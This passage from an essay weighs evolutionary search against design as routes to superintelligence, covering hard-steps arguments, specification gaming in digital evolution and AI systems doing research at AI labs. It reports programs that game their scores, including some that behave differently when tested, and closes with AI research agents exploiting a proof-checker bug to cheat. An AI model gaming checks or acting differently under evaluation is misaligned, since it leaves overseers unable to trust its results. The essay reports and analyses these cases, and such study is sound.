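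This is good evidence that evolution didn't need extraordinary luck to get from simple nervous systems to the intelligence of a crow. It can't show how hard the earlier stages were, because all these animals share them. Life, complex cells and the first neurons could each have been extremely improbable, and octopuses and people would still have inherited them from the same ancestors. The common ancestor may also have had some inconspicuous feature that made clever brains possible later. Eyes, for example, evolved in many separate lineages, but they all use a family of light-sensitive proteins that was already present in their common ancestor.

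It also doesn't cover the stage from crow to human. An octopus may think in a way that works well for an octopus but can't develop much further, just as Deep Blue's methods didn't carry over to problems outside chess. No other living species has reached our level of intelligence, perhaps because the last stage is hard, or because the first species to complete it prevents others from following. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) suggests that humanlike intelligence may have evolved several times among our close relatives before our species drove the others to extinction.

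### What the timing of evolution shows

Evidence about the other stages comes from dates. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that people had appeared about halfway through the Sun's expected lifetime. He saw no reason why biological evolution and stars should have similar timescales. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than that, we should have found ourselves on a much younger Earth. Carter concluded that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a planet has, so on most planets it never does.

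He blamed this on a few hard steps. A hard step is one that would take longer, on average, than the planet's whole habitable life, even once everything it depends on is in place. If $n$ such steps have to happen in order, with average waiting times $a_1$ to $a_n$, the chance of completing them all by time $t$ is roughly

$$\frac{t^n}{n!\,a_1 a_2 \cdots a_n}$$

Now consider only the planets that succeed before they become uninhabitable at time $T$. The share of them that have already succeeded by time $t$ is

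$$\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^n$$

The waiting times cancel out, so dates can give some idea of how many hard steps there were, but not how hard each one was. Robin Hanson compared this to trying to pick five locks within an hour, when you only hear about the successes. In those successes, a lock that takes 100 hours on average and one that takes ten will both seem to have taken about 20 minutes.

The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and should stay habitable for roughly another 1.1 billion, so $t/T$ is about 0.8. With one hard step, 80% of successful planets would produce intelligence at least as early as ours did. With seven steps, 21% would, and with 20, about 1% would. Shulman concluded that there were probably between zero and seven hard steps. Carter originally allowed for only one or two, because he thought the Earth had several billion habitable years left. A shorter remaining time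 is consistent with more hard steps, and he revised his estimate in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007).

This evidence covers the whole history of life, including the stages we can't learn about from octopuses. It also limits how many hard steps could have happened recently. They should usually be hundreds of millions of years apart, so it's very unlikely that two occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Shulman thought there had probably been no more than one hard step since the first primates.

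But the hypothesis of one planet in a trillion easily passes this test. A single step with a one-in-a-trillion chance would make the outcome that rare, as would four steps with a chance of about one in a thousand each. The test rules out evolution needing hundreds of unlikely steps, but it doesn't rule out evolution needing one extremely unlikely step.

Some kinds of luck don't affect the dates of evolutionary steps. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) describes "try-once" steps, which succeed or fail immediately and allow no second attempt. In a possible example from Shulman and Bostrom, nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but the first design takes over every niche, and only a few designs can develop into human intelligence. Most planets would then never evolve anything smarter than a clever worm. The lucky planets where human intelligence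 did evolve would still have a normal timetable.

### How much luck adds to the computation

*Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, a LessWrong discussion, argues that even if intelligence evolves on only one planet in a trillion, the estimates of evolution's computation could need to be multiplied by much less than a trillion. If success requires $n$ hard steps, running one search twice as long makes success $2^n$ times as likely, whereas running two separate searches only doubles the chance. A single search with a $10^{-k}$ chance of success would therefore have to run about $10^{k/n}$ times as long to reach roughly even odds.

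The discussion uses Hanson's work on why we see no aliens to put the chance at about $10^{-20}$ per planet. The table gives the correction for that figure and for one in a trillion.

| Hard steps | One planet in a trillion | One planet in $10^{20}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10^{12}$ | $10^{20}$ |
| 2 | $10^{6}$ | $10^{10}$ |
| 4 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 7 | about 50 | about 700 |
| 10 | about 16 | 100 |

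Ten steps, the number favoured in the discussion, gives a factor of only 100. Ten is more than Shulman's upper limit of seven but not impossible, since about 11% of successful planets would then be as early as ours. The correction grows very quickly as the number of steps falls. The factor of a million in Ahuja and Schmidt's review corresponds to two steps at odds of one in a trillion, or a little over three at $10^{-20}$.

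These smaller factors apply only if more time makes the steps more likely. If evolution got stuck with the wrong nervous system on most planets, running the same simulation for longer wouldn't help. The programmer would have to start again, perhaps a trillion times, unless someone could recognise the dead end and prevent it. One participant also objected that the odds could be arbitrarily bad in an infinite universe, so no finite correction would be sure to be large enough.

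But a computer wouldn't have to repeat every step. If most of the luck was needed for the origin of life, a search that starts with working neural networks doesn't need that luck. The worst case for evolving a mind is that the hard step came late, between apes and humans. The writer who started the discussion thinks this change happened too quickly to have been a hard step, because intervals that short would imply about 100 hard steps in all. Shulman and Bostrom are more cautious and allow for one. A single recent hard step is less surprising if many animals had been in a position to take it for hundreds of millions of years, starting long before there were apes.

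### Language, oxygen and the hard-steps model

In *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) argue that the origins of the genetic code and of symbolic language were both inherently hard transitions. The second is their candidate for a late hard step. In both cases, a code is useless without something to interpret it, the interpreter depends on the code, and both need feedback to keep working together. This is like the program repair that needs three edits at once.

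They present this as a conjecture. If they're right, the cleverness of crows and octopuses is weak evidence about the chance of getting to human intelligence, because language came afterwards. Programmers can supply a working code and interpreter from the start, since every programming language has them. They could also supply human language, but then the search would no longer repeat what evolution did.

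Mills and colleagues question whether there were any hard steps. Carter assumed that nothing would hold evolution back if intelligence were easy to evolve, but they point out that the air has reliably contained enough oxygen for people for only about the last 400 million years, or 9% of the Earth's existence. Humans may therefore have appeared late because the conditions they needed came late. Mills and colleagues also doubt that a step was improbable just because it seems to have happened only once. Other lineages may have taken it and died out without leaving fossils, or the first to take it may have prevented later ones from doing so.

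On this view, much of the 4.5 billion years was spent waiting for the planet to change, and a computer wouldn't have to wait. The formula for hard steps also gives a more encouraging result if the period suitable for humans began with the oxygen, 400 million years ago. That period would last about another billion years, so we arrived less than a third of the way through it. With one hard step in that period, about 29% of successful planets would be as early as ours, but with three only about 2% would. One late hard step is therefore still quite possible, but several are unlikely.

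Mills and colleagues don't claim to have disproved the hard-steps model. Their alternative also requires the environmental changes to have been likely. If it took great luck for the air to fill with oxygen, the improbable step was geological rather than biological. If they are right, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on old Earth-like planets, so they expect studies of planets around other stars to help decide between the two models. Brewer and colleagues still treat our late arrival as weak evidence that life rarely becomes intelligent. They also find that life could be very rare elsewhere even though it started early on Earth.

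### What remains of the existence proof

Evolution produced the human mind, and no selection effect casts doubt on that. But this one success didn't entitle Leitl to assume that the method usually works, and an engineer choosing a method needs to know how often it works.

Evolution produced animals as clever as crows from simple nervous systems several times, so the case that it can be repeated is strongest for that part of our history. This matters a good deal, because much of what AI designers have to work out probably evolved after the first neurons. The case is much weaker for the step from crow-level to human intelligence, and a superintelligence would have to go beyond that.

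Gradient training doesn't have this problem, because researchers would have been around to see it fail. They did see it fail for years on large networks, so its later success is ordinary evidence that the method works. Engineers can also use what evolution produced, however lucky the result was. They can study brains and train models on human writing, and neither is any harder if Earth was the only planet in a trillion to produce them.

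## Whether too few people can design such a system

Engineers can only use what evolution produced if there are enough of them to do the work. Leitl thought there weren't, so he expected the winning method to be one that doesn't need skilled designers. He said so bluntly in July 1998, replying to Dan Clemmensen, another subscriber to the Extropians list. Clemmensen had called productivity in hardware and software development "horrible", though he thought a breakthrough was possible. He expected the first superintelligence to begin as a human programmer combined with a set of development tools. Leitl replied that the human was "just the primer" and would be disposable once the process was running.

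The argument from a shortage of designers also depends on how much designing there is to do. Somebody has to invent a good idea only once, and then any competent team can copy it, as language model developers copied attention and Adam. A shortage matters most in a project like Cyc, where people had to write the rules themselves, and much less where people write a short program that learns the rest. For the argument to work, evolving a system must also take fewer experts than designing one. Leitl assumed it would, because the user of an evolutionary algorithm only has to define fitness.

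### Scores that missed the point

Defining fitness is harder than it sounds. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of evolutionary experiments that surprised the people running them. In many of these, candidates earned a high score without doing the task. Lehman and colleagues think this is probably the most common way digital evolution surprises its users, and compare it to a genie who grants wishes too literally.

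In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures built from blocks and scored them on their average ground speed over ten seconds. He hoped they would evolve legs or a snake-like crawl. Instead they became tall and rigid and gained speed by falling over, so Sims had to let each creature settle before he started timing it.

Krcah later bred similar creatures to jump. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some evolved into tall towers that never moved. He then scored them by how far the block that started lowest got from the ground. The resulting jumps looked nearly ten times as good, but when he watched them, he saw a heavy head on a long thin pole, which toppled over and swung its foot into the air.

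GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolving them, shows the same problem in software. It scores a program by the number of tests it passes. When researchers gave it a faulty sorting program, their tests checked only whether the output was in order, so GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which counts as sorted. In another experiment, the tests compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and then it and every other candidate got perfect scores. When researchers limited each program's processor time, GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which uses none.

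People fixed these faults by rewriting the score or forbidding the behaviour, and the search then produced properly repaired programs. Each fix was obvious once somebody had seen the failure. A human programmer knows without a test that a sorted list should contain the numbers that went in. Anyone who writes a fitness function has to include this sort of knowledge, and usually finds out what is missing only when a candidate exploits the gap.

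Charles Ofria, one of the Avida researchers, needed several attempts to stop self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He wanted to study how they cope with frequent mutations without an increase in speed. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system tested the mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds eventually rose anyway, because the test environment always supplied the same inputs and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they detected them.

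Ofria then varied the inputs to match those in the main environment. Programs evolved to perform the speed-boosting tasks only some of the time. A program that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could then copy itself faster. He finally succeeded by tracking speeds along each line of descent and deleting any program that would have outpaced its ancestors.

This is the most worrying case for anyone who hopes to select for intelligence or good behaviour. Selection kept the programs that behaved differently under test, though they had no intention of deceiving Ofria, and it took an expert in digital evolution to work out what was happening.

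### Faults in the simulator and the encoding

The score can also be reasonable while the simulation is flawed. In 1997 Feldt tried to evolve a controller that brings aircraft to a smooth stop on a carrier. He expected this to take many generations, but solutions with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once. They braked so violently that the calculated force became too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, which the simulator treated as a very gentle landing.

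William Punch worked with physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using a force model that the physicists trusted. The search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected the model, but the next results broke another physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

Sometimes a designer's shortcut causes the trouble. In a project on soft robots, Cheney and colleagues used a simulator that saved computation by taking longer time steps for smaller bodies. The robots shrank to a few cells, and the longer steps let their feet sink into the ground between steps. The simulator then pushed the feet back out, so the robots drifted across the floor by vibrating. To stop this, the researchers increased the damping at ground contact, raised the minimum body size and changed how the simulator chose its time steps.

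The encoding matters too. In a 1997 student competition at the University of Texas, programs played five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an infinite board. One entry was an evolved neural network whose output could express moves very far from the centre. Evolution favoured such moves because they won many games when opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include them, ran out of memory and crashed.

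These stories are 32 of the best from 90 submissions, so they don't show how often such failures happen. Many also end well. For example, after Sims patched his simulator, his creatures evolved several interesting ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

Recognising a bad result is also easier than designing a good one, which helps Leitl's argument because a few experts who check results might replace many who design. Anyone can see that a tower falling over isn't walking. In another of the stories, a search for underground rock layouts got excellent scores on a standard geological measure, but an expert said nobody with "even the smallest experience" could accept the results. But Leitl wanted to bring the number of human experts as close to zero as possible, and these experiments needed people who understood the task well enough to notice when a high score was wrong. There may be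 nobody who can do this for a mind that is supposed to surpass its examiners.

Pretraining a language model largely avoids the problem. Scoring the model's predictions takes a line or two of code, the text supplies the right answers, and it's hard to get a good score on new text without predicting it well. If a shortage of experts favours any method, it's probably pretraining. Reinforcement learning does need somebody to design scores, and it has failures much like GenProg's.

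### AI models as designers

Leitl also assumed that every new designer takes decades to produce. That was true of people, and in 2000 only people could do the work. A trained model can now do part of it, and a company with enough chips can start another copy at any time.

The change is easiest to see in coding. Before February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase. By May 2026, it wrote more than 80%, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

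Code is a poor measure of design, though, because somebody still has to decide what the code should do. Anthropic says its own employees begin with tasks that someone else has specified, go on to goals for which they choose the approach, and eventually decide which problems are worth working on. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions in which people worked with its coding agent between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. So in this period AI was making experts more productive, which eases a shortage of experts without making expertise less useful.

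There are signs that AI models are getting better at choosing the next step in research. Anthropic tested Claude at difficult points in real research sessions, where the researcher had to decide what to do next. Claude's choice matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The figure relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models and depends a good deal on what counts as leading. Campbell (2026) reasonably put the word in quotation marks in the title *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. But if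 Anthropic used the same definition throughout, a generous definition alone can't easily explain such a large rise in six months.

Google DeepMind has gone in the same direction but has given no figures. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Gemini's development, said on the company's podcast in November 2026 that AI agents now control part of its computing power and use it to run experiments for the next Gemini model. *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the agents choose the experiments and manage the budget for them. *Deepmind* (Schock, 2026) reports that Kavukcuoglu also said recursive self-improvement was still some way off and described each generation of Gemini as a hand-built one-off with no finished recipe.

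All this has sped up research much less than Claude's share of the code might suggest. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but didn't yet believe it was twice as fast. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast, and doubling the speed this way would require half of the work to take no time.

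The long-run effect on the supply of designers could be much larger. Research usually gets harder as a field matures. By one estimate, keeping up Moore's law takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s, and training that many people takes years. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, uses this estimate to compare people with machines. ("AGI" is roughly human-level AI, and "ASI" is superintelligence.) The paper puts the growth of effective computing power, which includes gains in efficiency, at about tenfold a year. At that rate, a company could run 18 times as many artificial researchers for the same money after about 15 months. This only works if the artificial researchers are as good as human ones, and they would still have to wait for their experiments to finish.

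### How good the new designers are

Epoch AI tested this condition on its own work. It gave models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded them by the standard it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Newer models followed within weeks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, and that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. If the two rounds of tests are comparable, the best score rose a lot in a month, but these models still couldn't do a whole job unaided.

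The models' shortcomings matter more here than the averages. In research tasks they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

An evolutionary loop around the model could reduce its reliance on first attempts, but would help less with its lack of new ideas. The loop would also need an independent score, because a model that prefers its own work is a bad judge of the variants it produces. These results come from tasks at one small organisation, Epoch. A lab whose agents run training experiments gets a measured result from each experiment, so Epoch's tasks are probably a better guide to the parts of research in which someone has to decide what is worth doing.

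Genewein and colleagues discuss a possible deeper cause, which they call the abstraction barrier. One of them, Alexander Lerchner, argues that systems trained on human writing inherit human concepts and may be unable to form fundamentally new ones. The group thinks a model trained only on science from before Newton would be very unlikely to reason its way to relativity. But most human engineers don't invent new concepts either, and AlphaEvolve found a better way to multiply matrices by recombining known techniques. The barrier is a serious objection only if designing a superintelligence requires an idea unlike anything people have written down.

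### Design, evolution or both

Suppose an agent at an AI company tries 1,000 changes to a training recipe and keeps the ten that help. If it picked the changes at random, this would be an evolutionary search. If it noticed from earlier results that the learning steps were too large, made them smaller, and ran an experiment to check the change, most people would call that design. AI-led research does some of both, as human research always has.

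The number of trials roughly indicates the balance between search and design. AutoML-Zero could run trillions of programs because each one took a fraction of a millisecond. Nobody can run trillions of experiments on large models, so an agent has to rule out most ideas before testing them, by reading earlier results and predicting what will help. This makes AI-led research closer to Turing's experimenter than to anything Leitl proposed. But the agents are designing training code, and gradient descent still produces the resulting model's weights. A superintelligence built this way would therefore be trained, with most of its training designed by other trained systems.

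Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, which they say should be more capable than large organisations of people. They don't list evolution or explicit design as a separate route. The middle column of the table summarises their account, and the last column relates each route to the debate between evolution and design.

| Route | What happens | Main source of new abilities |
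|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Developers use more computing power, data and larger models | Training |
| New paradigm | A new architecture or way of training replaces the present one | Design by people or AI models |
| Groups of agents | Many human-level AIs together surpass any one of them | Planned organisation, or competition between agents |
| Recursive improvement | AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI | Mostly design by AI models |

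They expect several of these routes to advance at once, with gains on one helping the others. The route through groups of agents leaves the most room for unplanned evolution, since they think superintelligence could emerge from a market of AI agents under competitive pressure. Bostrom's 1998 definition would exclude such a collective because it isn't a single intellect.

Genewein and colleagues use evolutionary names for the mechanisms of recursive improvement. In genetic improvement, AI systems produce better code, architectures and chips for their successors. Memetic improvement works through reusable results such as proofs, software tools and training data. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, improved this way by learning from its own games while its design stayed fixed. Cooperative improvement comes from specialisation, which frees resources for more specialisation.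 Their example is that Einstein couldn't have worked out general relativity if he'd had to grow his own food.

Code is like genes because it determines what a system can become, but it doesn't have to change through random mutation. An AI that rewrites its successor's code for a reason is doing what Yudkowsky wanted a seed AI to do, although he expected people to write the first version by hand.

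Even if designers become plentiful, the difficulty of evaluating their systems could slow progress. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem. Nobody knows how to build a practical test of general intelligence beyond the human level, and people can't check superhuman work fast enough. AI could help write new tests, or developers could reward open-ended goals such as scientific progress, but feedback on such goals tends to be rare and slow.

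Capable AI research agents also find the same kind of loopholes as GenProg. In a 2026 study by Paglieri and others that Genewein and colleagues describe, a group of AI agents tried to prove harder and harder mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found that a bug in the automatic proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and other agents then used the trick on problems they hadn't solved. Several agents objected, pointed out the cheating to the rest, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. Paglieri thinks they could have contained the cheating if they had been able to penalise the cheats or call in the experimenters.
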